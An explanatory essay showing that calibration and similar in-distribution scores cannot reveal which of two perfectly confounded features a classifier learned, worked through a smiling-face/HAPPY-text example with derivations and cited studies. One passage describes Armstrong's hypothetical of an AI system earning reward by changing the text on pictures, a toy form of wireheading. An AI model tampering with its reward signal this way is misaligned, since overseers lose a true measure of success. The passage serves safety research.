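# Why calibration on the training distribution cannot show which of two perfectly confounded concepts a classifier learned

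## The setting: two features that agree on every training example

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers also give a probability for each category, called the classifier's confidence. Designers usually build a classifier by training it, which means they collect inputs, label each one with the correct category, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. They don't have to specify which property of the inputs the program should use. It may use the property they had in mind, or another one that happened to go with the labels in their collection.

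Designers often decide whether to trust a classifier's probabilities by checking its calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In an example from *Probability calibration*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, about 80% of the cases that a well-calibrated classifier puts near 0.8 are positive. Good calibration doesn't show which property a classifier uses when two properties agree on every input that training can produce. A classifier that uses one property can give the same probabilities on all those inputs as a classifier that uses the other, so no check of the probabilities there can tell the two classifiers apart.

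### The photographs

Suppose a team collects photographs of faces, each with a word written across it in large letters. Every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face carries SAD. The team labels the smiling photographs 1 and the unsmiling ones 0, then trains a classifier to predict the label. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a case like this in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

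A feature is a property that a program can compute from the input. Two features matter here, the expression on the face and the text across it, and either one is enough to predict every label in the collection. They are perfectly confounded: they agree on every input that the training distribution can produce. (The training distribution is the source of the photographs, described by how often it yields each kind.)

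A classifier could plausibly learn the text instead of the expression. Many systems that handle both images and language process the images with CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. According to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), irrelevant words inside a picture make CLIP models respond more to the meaning of the words and less to what the picture shows.

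Crossing the two features gives four kinds of photograph.

| | Text: HAPPY | Text: SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Smiling face** | in training, label 1 | never in training |
| **Unsmiling face** | never in training | in training, label 0 |

The training set contains only two of the four combinations of expression and text. The other two are the conflict inputs, on which the features disagree. For example, given a smiling face marked SAD, a classifier that uses expression outputs 1, while one that uses text outputs 0.

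Examples that would fill an empty cell in the training data can still exist outside it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a text version of the same table, made by filtering a set of restaurant reviews. The researchers kept only the positive reviews that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not, so a mention of ambiance perfectly predicts sentiment in the 4,038 training reviews. They also had 4,279 counter-examples to use as test cases, about as many as the training reviews.

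### Support and held-out data

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Perfect confounding means that the two features agree on the whole support, which is a stronger claim than that they agree on every photograph collected. If one photograph in 10,000 were a conflict input, a collection of 10,000 would still contain none about 37% of the time. The team would then see two empty cells even though the features were not perfectly confounded, and it would eventually find a conflict input if it kept collecting photographs.

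Designers normally test a classifier on a held-out test set, which is a set of examples they keep back from training. This guards against memorisation, since a program that had only stored the training photographs would do badly on new ones. But held-out photographs usually come from the same distribution as the training photographs (they are in-distribution), so although they show new faces, they have the same support and the same two empty cells.

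Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation with real medical images in *SpurBreast*. The task was to identify which magnetic resonance images of the breast contained a tumour. Some scanners had a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and others 3 tesla, a difference the researchers could not see in the images. They divided the patients so that all images with tumours came from one type of scanner and all images without tumours came from the other. This held in both the training data and the validation data, the held-out images they used to choose between models. Two standard networks reached about 99% accuracy on both datasets. The test patients had been picked at random beforehand, so scanner type was not linked to tumours in their images. On these patients, accuracy fell to 52% for one network and 55% for the other, because the networks were labelling every 1.5-tesla image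 as a tumour and every 3-tesla image as healthy.

The task itself was learnable. Networks trained on a random split with the same number of patients scored 77% and 81% in testing. Their validation scores, 75% and 76%, were much lower than those of the confounded networks, so choosing by validation score would have favored the networks that detected the scanner. When Won and colleagues repeated the confounded experiment ten times with different patients, validation accuracy was near 100% and test accuracy near 50% every time.

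### The adopted concept and the intended concept

The concept the face classifier adopted is the feature its outputs depend on, and the intended concept is the feature the team wanted it to use. The first is a fact about the program and the second is a fact about the team, but they are easy to confuse.

The team may have wanted to detect smiles, or it may have wanted a program that reads words in pictures. In the second case, text would be the intended concept and expression would be the spurious one, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the designers want. The photographs, labels and finished program could be identical in both cases. Whether the classifier learned the right concept depends on both which concept it learned and which one the team wanted. Someone who understood the program completely would still have to ask the team about its goal, and the answer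 wouldn't show which concept the program had learned. From here on, we assume the team wants to detect expression, so text is the spurious concept.

Researchers can study which feature a classifier adopts without designating one as the intended feature. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, generated pictures of simple shapes that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. With just colour and shape, each taking three numbered values, labelling the pictures by colour normally gives a different task from labelling them by shape. If every picture's colour number equals its shape number, the two sets of labels are identical, and both tasks have the same data set. Scimeca and colleagues call this a diagonal training set, because its pictures fill only the diagonal of a table of colours against shapes. To find out which feature a trained network had adopted,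 they tested it on pictures from off the diagonal.

They scored each network over all the cells, once for each way of labelling them. In the faces table, with equally many photographs in each cell, a classifier that uses only expression would score 100% when the examiner labels by expression. It would score 50% when the examiner labels by text, because it would be right in the two filled cells and wrong in the two conflict cells. Networks of three quite different designs all scored far higher when the cells were labelled by colour than by any other feature, although the other features predicted the training labels just as well. This finding is about which feature the networks adopted, and no one had intended them to learn colour in particular.

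Perfect confounding also does not determine how much a network will rely on the spurious feature. Won and colleagues built another split in which all the images with tumours came from Caucasian patients and all the images without tumours came from Asian patients. The same two networks scored 72% and 71% in testing, well above their results with the scanners.

Psychologists use the same four cells to study people. In the face–word Stroop task, as described in *Women with premenstrual syndrome exhibit bodily information processing and a moderate deficit*, participants see a happy or angry face with the word "happy" or "angry" across it in red, and experimenters tell them to ignore the word and name the expression. A conflict between face and word only distracts participants, because they know which feature counts. The face classifier gets no such instruction, and its training labels fit both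 features.

### Conflict is different from novelty

A smiling face marked SAD, a photograph of a dog and a face marked MERRY all lie outside the support of the training distribution. People who work on machine learning often call all three out-of-distribution, which is correct but hides a difference that matters here. The word MERRY never appeared in training, whereas smiles and the word SAD each appeared thousands of times, though never together. The classifier may therefore recognise both the smile and the word SAD easily. If it outputs 0 when the team wanted it to classify expressions, it may have recognised the word correctly, and its mistake is that it based its output on the word.

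*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines this distinction formally. It describes each input by its attributes, here an expression and a word. Pairing every expression that occurs in training with every word that occurs in training gives the product set, which has four members for the photographs. In a compositional shift, the test data contain some combinations that never occur in training, but every test combination is in the product set. Adding conflict inputs to the test data meets this definition, but adding MERRY does not, because MERRY is not among the training values.

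Their main theorem also shows how much it matters that two cells are empty and not one. Each combination can be written as a row of four digits, the first two for smiling and unsmiling and the last two for HAPPY and SAD, so the filled cells are (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). Mahajan and colleagues assume that each attribute adds its own separate term to the logarithm of an image's probability. Under that assumption, a model of the same form that fits the observed combinations exactly is also right about any new combination whose row is a weighted sum of the observed rows, with weights that add up to one. They prove that the guarantee does not extend to any other combination.

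Now suppose that training also included unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, or (0,1,1,0). The remaining cell would be within reach, since

(1,0,1,0) − (0,1,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,0,0,1),

which is the smiling face marked SAD. Their own running example has this form: pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water and on land, with only the waterbirds on land missing from training. With just the two original cells the sum cannot work. Weights of *a* and 1 − *a* always give (*a*, 1 − *a*, *a*, 1 − *a*), and the target would need *a* to be 1 in the first place and 0 in the third. Their method even starts from data that record both attributes of every image. That would not help the team with the photographs, because a column for expression and a column for text would be the same column twice.

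Much research on spurious features deals with an easier case, in which every cell has some examples but a few cells have very few. Designers can then give the rare examples more weight in training. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, note that such methods struggle when the rare cells have too few examples. An empty cell is the extreme case, because it has no examples to weight.

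### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong's concern, developed with Rebecca Gorman, extended beyond image classifiers. In the interview he presented the photographs as a toy version of wireheading, in which an AI system gets its reward by tampering with the signal meant to measure success. In his example, the system's reward depends on whether pictures count as happy or sad. The system then becomes able to change the text on the pictures, and unsmiling faces marked HAPPY start to appear. Until then, nobody had needed to specify whether the reward was for smiles or for words.

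Armstrong and Gorman call this model splintering, which means that the features or concepts behind a goal stop going together when the world, or the system's picture of it, changes. The short primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the concept of death. Doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went along with it. Heart surgery made it possible to stop the heart without the other two, so the definition had to change. The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept safely from a narrow training context to a more general one, keeping as much of its meaning as possible. For the photographs, Armstrong wants a system that notices when expression and text separate and generates both as candidates, so that a person can say which one was meant. His group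 has published a benchmark for this task using similar images.

The number of candidate features is partly a human judgement. In Armstrong's example, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of the top zero, also predicts the label, so a classifier could use hundreds of features. In his view, further data single out the useful ones by showing which features do not always agree. A classifier trained on the photographs could also go by the corners of the mouth, the narrowing of the eyes, the letter H, or the fact that HAPPY has five letters and SAD has three. Any two of these that agree on every training photograph are perfectly confounded, just as expression and text are.

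## What calibration measures and what it ignores

Consider a classifier *f* for two labels, 1 and 0. For an input *x* it outputs *f*(*x*), its probability that the label is 1. Let X be a random input from some distribution and Y its label. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on that distribution if

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p

for every probability p that it outputs. The left-hand side is the average label among the inputs that get the output p. Since every label is 0 or 1, that average is the fraction of positives.

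*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) reports that meteorologists first studied calibration in rain forecasts, and notes that a calibrated classifier need not output the true probability for each input. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.5 for a hundred patients, fifty with symptoms that make illness certain and fifty with symptoms that rule it out. The classifier is calibrated on these patients, although 0.5 is wrong for every one of them.

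A reliability diagram plots the classifier's outputs on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of positives on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) discusses a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain when it rains 20% of the time. This point lies below the diagonal because the forecast is too high.

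The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE(f) = E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ].

A test set rarely contains many inputs with exactly the same output, so researchers group similar outputs into bins. For each bin, they calculate the difference between the average output and the observed frequency, then weight it by the bin's share of the inputs. Here is an example with 100 inputs and three bins.

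| Outputs | Inputs | Average output | Positives | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 40 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.06.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. The middle bin looks perfect, but it might consist of ten inputs with output 0.4, six of them positive, and ten with output 0.6, four of them positive. Each output is then wrong by 0.2, and putting the two groups in separate bins would raise the ECE from 0.06 to 0.10.

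*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a proof that no method can estimate the squared version of ECE accurately for every possible distribution, however large the test set. The paper proposes a different measure, which compares the errors on inputs with neighbouring outputs. But even an exact value of the ECE would not show which feature a classifier uses.

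### Any feature yields a calibrated predictor

Let φ be any feature at all, and write φ(x) for its value on the input x. Define a predictor by

f_φ(x) = E[Y | φ(X) = φ(x)].

This predictor finds the value of φ on the input and outputs the frequency of positives among all inputs with that value. It is perfectly calibrated, whatever φ is. To see why, take all the inputs on which it outputs p. They may have several different values of φ, but positives make up a fraction p of the inputs with each of those values. They therefore make up a fraction p of all these inputs together, which is what calibration requires. In symbols,

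E[Y | f_φ(X)] = E[ E[Y | φ(X)] | f_φ(X) ] = E[ f_φ(X) | f_φ(X) ] = f_φ(X).

The first equality is the tower rule, which lets one compute an average by first averaging within subgroups and then averaging the results. It applies because the value of φ fixes the output. The second equality substitutes the definition of f_φ, and the third holds because the average of a quantity, given its own value, is that value. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) uses the same argument for any transformation of a classifier's inputs. Gupta and colleagues prove the converse as well: every perfectly calibrated predictor has this form for some φ. (One can always take φ to be the predictor's own output.)

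The theorem holds even without confounding. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of faces, 500 of them smiling, and this time the word written across each face is sometimes wrong. HAPPY appears on 500 photographs, of which 450 show a smile, and SAD appears on the other 500, of which 50 do. Half of the photographs were taken outdoors, and 300 of these show a smile, compared with 200 of those taken indoors. A text-based predictor outputs 0.9 for HAPPY and 0.1 for SAD, while a setting-based predictor outputs 0.6 for outdoors and 0.4 for indoors. Both are perfectly calibrated on this collection, with an ECE of zero. Yet the two features disagree on at least 300 photographs, since the text matches the expression on 900 of them and the setting on only 600.

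A feature φ can even have the same value on every input. The predictor then always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of positives, which is 0.5 here. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this constant predictor as an example of perfect calibration, and Dawid had made the same point about a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain. If φ is instead the whole input, the predictor outputs the true probability for each input. The ECE is zero in both cases and for every other choice of φ.

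A feature is distinct from its output map, the rule that turns the feature's value into a probability. Every feature has some output map that makes the predictor calibrated, but training may not find it. For example, a network that relies on the text might output 0.99 for HAPPY when the right figure is 0.9. The team could correct this afterwards by replacing each output with the frequency it observes for that output on held-out photographs, though with finite data the calibration would be approximate. The corrected network would still rely on the text. Calibration therefore measures how well the output map suits the feature the classifier uses, whatever that feature is.

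### The Brier score and sharpness

The text is a better guide to the expression than the setting is, and some scores reflect this, including the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the output and the label, so lower is better. Calibration accounts for only part of the score.

To separate the parts, group the inputs by output. Let w_k be the share of inputs that get the output p_k, let q_k be the frequency of positives among them, and let ȳ be the base rate. Within one group the average squared error is

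q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k).

The last term is the variance of the labels within the group. Its average over all groups equals the overall variance of the labels minus the variance between groups:

Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)².

Putting these together gives

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out this derivation, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the three-part split to a 1973 paper by Murphy. The parts have standard names:

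- Reliability, Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)², is the squared calibration error. Despite the name, a low value is good, and a perfectly calibrated predictor has zero.
- Resolution, Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)², is the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. It enters with a minus sign, so more resolution means a better score.
- Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on the labels. It is also the Brier score of a predictor that always outputs the base rate.

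The uncertainty for the 1,000 photographs is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The text predictor splits them into two equal groups with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1. Both frequencies are 0.4 from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. The setting predictor's resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. The last row of the table adds the overconfident network, which uses the text but outputs 0.99 and 0.01.

| Predictor | Outputs | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
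|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Setting | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Text | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Text, overconfident | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 |

Choosing among these predictors by ECE would be a mistake. The overconfident network has an ECE of 0.09, worse than the base-rate predictor, which ignores the photographs and has an ECE of 0. But the overconfident network has a far better Brier score than both the base-rate predictor and the setting predictor.

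The three calibrated predictors differ in sharpness, which is how far the outputs move from the base rate towards 0 or 1 while staying calibrated. When reliability is zero, resolution measures this. Definitions of sharpness vary between authors. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses "sharpness" for uncertainty minus resolution, which is the average variance that remains within the groups, so a lower number is better there.

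Sharpness distinguishes the text from the setting only because the text is more closely linked to the label. A third feature that matched the label on a different 900 photographs, with the same balance of errors, would have the same values in the table as the text. In the first collection, where expression and text both match every label, either feature gives a resolution of 0.25 and a Brier score of zero. The sharper feature is also not always the intended one. In the breast-scan experiment, the networks that detected the scanner had far better validation scores than the networks that had to detect tumours.

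### Calibration without any knowledge of the process

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain, Nature decides whether it rains, and the forecaster sees the outcome. Nature may choose any sequence of weather, including one designed to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

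If a forecaster follows a fixed rule without randomising, an adversary who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance. The adversary can send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so each forecast differs from the frequency of rain on the days it was given by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra show that if the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, and the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the result, the forecaster can bring the forecasts and the frequencies as close together as desired in the long run.

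Foster and Vohra's later review, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof that a forecaster can be well calibrated over a long run without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose first that the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including the odds of any random choices in it. The forecaster could then compute the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k for some large number k, and announce that. Over a long enough run, the calibration error would be small, so the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy Nature might use. By the minimax theorem of game theory, when one side's gain is the other's loss, as it is here, there must then be a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of Nature's strategies.

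Researchers are still speeding up this process. The classical bound on the total calibration error over T days grows in proportion to T^(2/3). For a million days, that is 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per day, times a constant. After more than two decades, Dagan and colleagues were the first to prove a bound with a smaller exponent, though they didn't give a figure. Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved a bound with an exponent of about 0.6629 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*.

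Good calibration is not evidence that the face classifier has any understanding. A forecaster who knows no meteorology can have the same calibration record as one who knows the true chance of rain each day. Stricter tests have a similar weakness. The 2011 review describes a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a finite number of days and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will nearly always pass. For any such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also nearly always pass by using a randomised strategy.

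The result does not concern features, since the forecaster in the game needs to observe only past forecasts and outcomes. It also depends on the forecaster learning the outcome after every forecast, whereas a trained classifier is normally fixed and gets no labels in use. A claim about confounded features needs its own argument, and for a fixed distribution the theorem about f_φ is simpler and more relevant.

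A forecaster can force calibration but cannot force down the Brier score in the same way. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100% and 0%, and the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. If rain instead came at random with a 50% chance each day, no forecaster could get a long-run score below 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, but they insist that calibration is still useful.

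### Decisions that rely on the probabilities

The use of calibration is clearest when someone has to act on a stated probability. Suppose a hospital must decide which of 1,000 patients to call back for a second scan, and 50 of them have tumours. A scan costs 1 unit and finds any tumour present. A missed tumour costs 10 units. Calling a patient back is worthwhile if the probability of a tumour is above 10%.

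A calibrated classifier gives 100 patients a 41% probability of having a tumour and the other 900 a probability of 1%. The hospital scans the 100 and misses the 9 tumours among the rest, for a total loss of 100 + 90 = 190. If the classifier instead gave the group of 100 a probability of 8%, the hospital would scan nobody, miss all 50 tumours and lose 500. The classifier would still separate the same two groups, but the wrong probability would lead the hospital to the wrong decision.

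The difference of 310 is the hospital's regret, the amount it could have saved by applying the best possible rule to the same outputs. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that average regret equals a calibration score if the score weights errors by the losses they cause in the decision. It also proves that calibrated forecasts leave no regret in the long run for any decision-maker whose gains and losses are bounded, even if the forecaster does not know what the decision is or what losses mistakes cause.

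A hospital can have no regret and still decide poorly. A classifier that gave every patient the base rate of 5% would also be calibrated. The hospital would then scan nobody and lose 500, which is the best response to that constant output because scanning everyone would lose 1,000. Reducing the loss to 190 requires a sharper classifier.

The guarantee also covers only patients from the distribution on which the classifier is calibrated. The expectation in the definition is an average over that distribution, so inputs that never occur in the distribution don't affect the average. If the hospital bought a new kind of scanner, the old calibration record would give no evidence about how often patients with an output of 41% have tumours.

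## The argument step by step

Classifiers that use different features can have identical calibration records if the features are perfectly confounded. To state this precisely, write c(x) for the expression in photograph x, with 1 for smiling and 0 for unsmiling, and s(x) for the text, with 1 for HAPPY and 0 for SAD. The argument has three premises:

1. Expression and text agree with probability 1 on a photograph X from the training distribution: P(c(X) = s(X)) = 1.
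2. Two classifiers share an output map g. One applies it to expression, so f_c(x) = g(c(x)), and the other applies it to text, so f_s(x) = g(s(x)).
3. The metric depends only on in-distribution inputs, the classifier's outputs for them, and their labels.

It follows that f_c and f_s get the same value on the metric. To prove this, draw a photograph X with label Y. With probability 1, c(X) and s(X) are the same number. Applying g to the same number gives the same result, so f_c(X) = f_s(X), and the triples

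(X, f_c(X), Y) and (X, f_s(X), Y)

coincide. The metric depends on nothing except such triples, so it has the same value for both classifiers.

The two classifiers get exactly the same score on a finite test set, not just the same score on average. Each photograph has zero probability of being a conflict input, so a set of n photographs also has zero probability of containing one.

The proof does not use the labels, so the result holds even if they are noisy or completely random. It also holds if the team records extra information about each photograph, such as the camera, the date and an annotator's note of the expression. The two sets of records would still be identical, and f_s would match the notes exactly as often as f_c.

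Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make a similar argument about predicted labels. In their example, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can go by either the animal or the background. They consider all classifiers whose average loss on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. They note that these classifiers make nearly identical predictions on training and held-out data, so those predictions cannot tell them apart.

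That argument works best when the labels are clean. If two classifiers each err on at most 1% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 2%. But if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, even an excellent classifier errs on about 10% of inputs, and two classifiers with that error rate could disagree on as many as 20%. Perfect confounding rules out this disagreement, because it makes the outputs equal whatever the error rate is. Extending the argument from labels to confidence also requires the shared output map, since two classifiers can predict the same labels with different probabilities.

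D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the best in-distribution model has to use a spurious feature, citing a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The surgeons may have known things that the image does not show, so ignoring the ink could make the score worse. With perfect confounding, a model that uses the intended concept scores the same in training as one that uses the other concept. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for data in which some combinations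 of values have zero probability. The two empty cells in the table of photographs are such combinations.

### Which scores the result covers

Accuracy, the Brier score, the ECE and the log loss depend only on outputs and labels, so the result applies to them directly. The log loss, which many networks minimise in training, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.

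Ranking scores compare pairs of inputs. The best known is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random positive gets a higher output than a random negative, with ties counting as half. Since f_c and f_s give every training photograph the same output, they rank every pair of training photographs the same way.

In selective prediction, a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Researchers then plot its accuracy on the inputs it answers against the share of inputs it answers. The two classifiers would decline the same photographs at every threshold, so their plots would be identical.

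Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single answer. It uses held-out data to choose a cutoff that makes the sets contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is how often the sets contain the correct label. If two classifiers give equal outputs on the held-out data, they get the same cutoff and the same sets, so their coverage is also the same. The 90% guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data, so it does not apply to conflict inputs.

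Calibration within subgroups cannot separate the two concepts either, even if the team chooses the subgroups with the confounding in mind. D'Amour and colleagues include this kind of check among their stress tests as a "stratified evaluation", in which the examiner splits a standard test set by some feature and compares performance across the parts. But splitting the photographs by text gives the same two groups as splitting them by expression. The subgroup that the team needs, unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, is empty, so its observed frequency of positives is undefined. Splitting by any other feature, such as age or camera, leaves the outputs of f_c and f_s equal within every group.

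### Why the output maps must match

Classifiers that use either feature can differ in calibration, though people sometimes state the result as if they were all equally calibrated. Suppose all smiling faces have label 1 and all unsmiling faces have label 0. One classifier uses expression and outputs 0.99 or 0.01. Another uses text and outputs 0.90 or 0.10. Both predict every label correctly, but the first has an ECE of 0.01 and the second an ECE of 0.10.

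It would be a mistake to infer that expression is the better-calibrated concept. Here are the ECEs for all four combinations of feature and output map:

| Feature | Outputs 0.99 and 0.01 | Outputs 0.90 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Text | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The ECE varies with the output map and not with the feature, and recalibration would bring all four values to zero.

Whatever score a classifier gets on the training distribution by applying some output map to expression, another classifier can get by applying the same map to text, so the best possible score is the same for both concepts. A difference in confidence between two real networks could still be a clue to which concept each had learned if training tended to produce different output maps for different features, but someone would have to establish that tendency by experiment.

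### A calculation with noisy labels

Now suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the examples at random. The calibrated output map is then g(1) = 0.9 and g(0) = 0.1. Besides f_c and f_s, there is a third classifier, the hedging classifier, which gives confident outputs where the two features agree and 0.5 where they conflict.

| Photograph | f_c | f_s | Hedging classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
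| Unsmiling, SAD | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smiling, SAD | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unsmiling, HAPPY | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Only the photographs in the top two rows occur in training, and all three classifiers have the same outputs there. They predict the recorded label correctly 90% of the time. Their squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 when the prediction is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong, so the Brier score is

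0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

The ECE is zero, as it was for the calibrated text predictor with the same outputs.

Next, the team builds a test set in which all four kinds of photograph are equally common. The labels follow expression, again with 10% of them wrong. f_c performs as before. On the conflict inputs, which are half of the test set, f_s matches the label only when the label is wrong, which is 10% of the time. Its average squared error on them is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Over the whole test set, its accuracy is 0.5 and its Brier score is (0.09 + 0.73)/2 = 0.41. Only half of the photographs to which it gives 0.9 show a smile, so 50% of them are labeled positive, 0.4 below its output. The photographs to which it gives 0.1 are also 50% positive, 0.4 above its output.

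The hedging classifier's squared error on a conflict input is always 0.25, so its Brier score is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Its output of 0.5 on these inputs favours neither label, so we count it as half right, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.7.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Training Brier score | Training ECE | Accuracy, all four cells | Brier score, all four cells | ECE, all four cells |
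|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_c | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| f_s | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Hedging | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0 |

The hedging classifier's ECE is zero on the new test set partly because the two kinds of conflict input happen to be equally common, so half of them are positive. If all the conflict inputs were smiling faces marked SAD, 90% of the photographs with output 0.5 would be positive, and the overall ECE would be 0.2. Low confidence on conflict inputs is also useful because it shows where the training data left the question open. If the team let the hedging classifier answer only when its confidence was at least 80%, it would decline every conflict input and be right on 90% of the rest. Under the same rule, f_s would answer everything and be right half the time.

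The hedging classifier also does better on average if the team has not decided which feature it wants. If the labels in the new test set followed text, f_c and f_s would exchange their results, while the hedging classifier would still score 0.17. Averaged over the two possibilities, the Brier score is 0.25 for either single-feature classifier. An observer who thought the two labelling rules equally likely would give a smiling face marked SAD a probability of

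0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

which is exactly what the hedging classifier outputs. An observer who was 80% sure that labels follow expression would say 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Training scores cannot reward any of this. Let a be a classifier's output for smiling faces marked SAD and b its output for unsmiling faces marked HAPPY. The pair (a, b) is (0.9, 0.1) for f_c, (0.1, 0.9) for f_s and (0.5, 0.5) for the hedging classifier. Neither number appears anywhere in the training loss, so every pair between 0 and 1 gives the same loss. On the test set with all four cells, where labels follow expression, the Brier score does depend on them:

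Brier score = 0.09 + ¼[(a − 0.9)² + (b − 0.1)²].

Lee and colleagues show a similar range of solutions in a small experiment with points on a plane. The training points fill two opposite quadrants, one for each label, leaving the other two empty. Many straight lines separate the two groups perfectly, including a vertical line, which uses only the horizontal coordinate, and a horizontal line, which uses only the vertical one. The researchers trained one network with twenty outputs, pushing them to differ on unlabelled points from all four quadrants. The twenty lines spanned the whole range of boundaries that fit the training data.

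Ordinary training produces only one of these solutions. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice as arbitrary if the training procedure is sensitive only to in-distribution performance, but it need not be random. In the experiment with coloured shapes, networks of three different designs all tended to classify by colour, so something about the networks or their training favoured that solution even though both solutions scored equally well.

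Averaging f_c and f_s would give the hedging classifier, since (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 on every conflict input. Ensembling, the common method of training several networks and averaging their outputs, produces this hedge only if the networks have learned different features. Lee and colleagues warn that the members of an ordinary ensemble all share a bias towards simple functions. For example, the average of five networks that all rely on the text would also rely on the text.

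### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle with the same structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) presents it, a thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after t will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is true.

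Suppose one forecaster is 99% sure that the next emerald will be green, and another is 99% sure that it will be grue. Before t, both give a 99% chance of green, so their calibration errors, Brier scores and log losses are identical. f_c and f_s have identical scores in training for the same reason. After t, the first forecaster still gives green a 99% chance, but the second gives it 1%.

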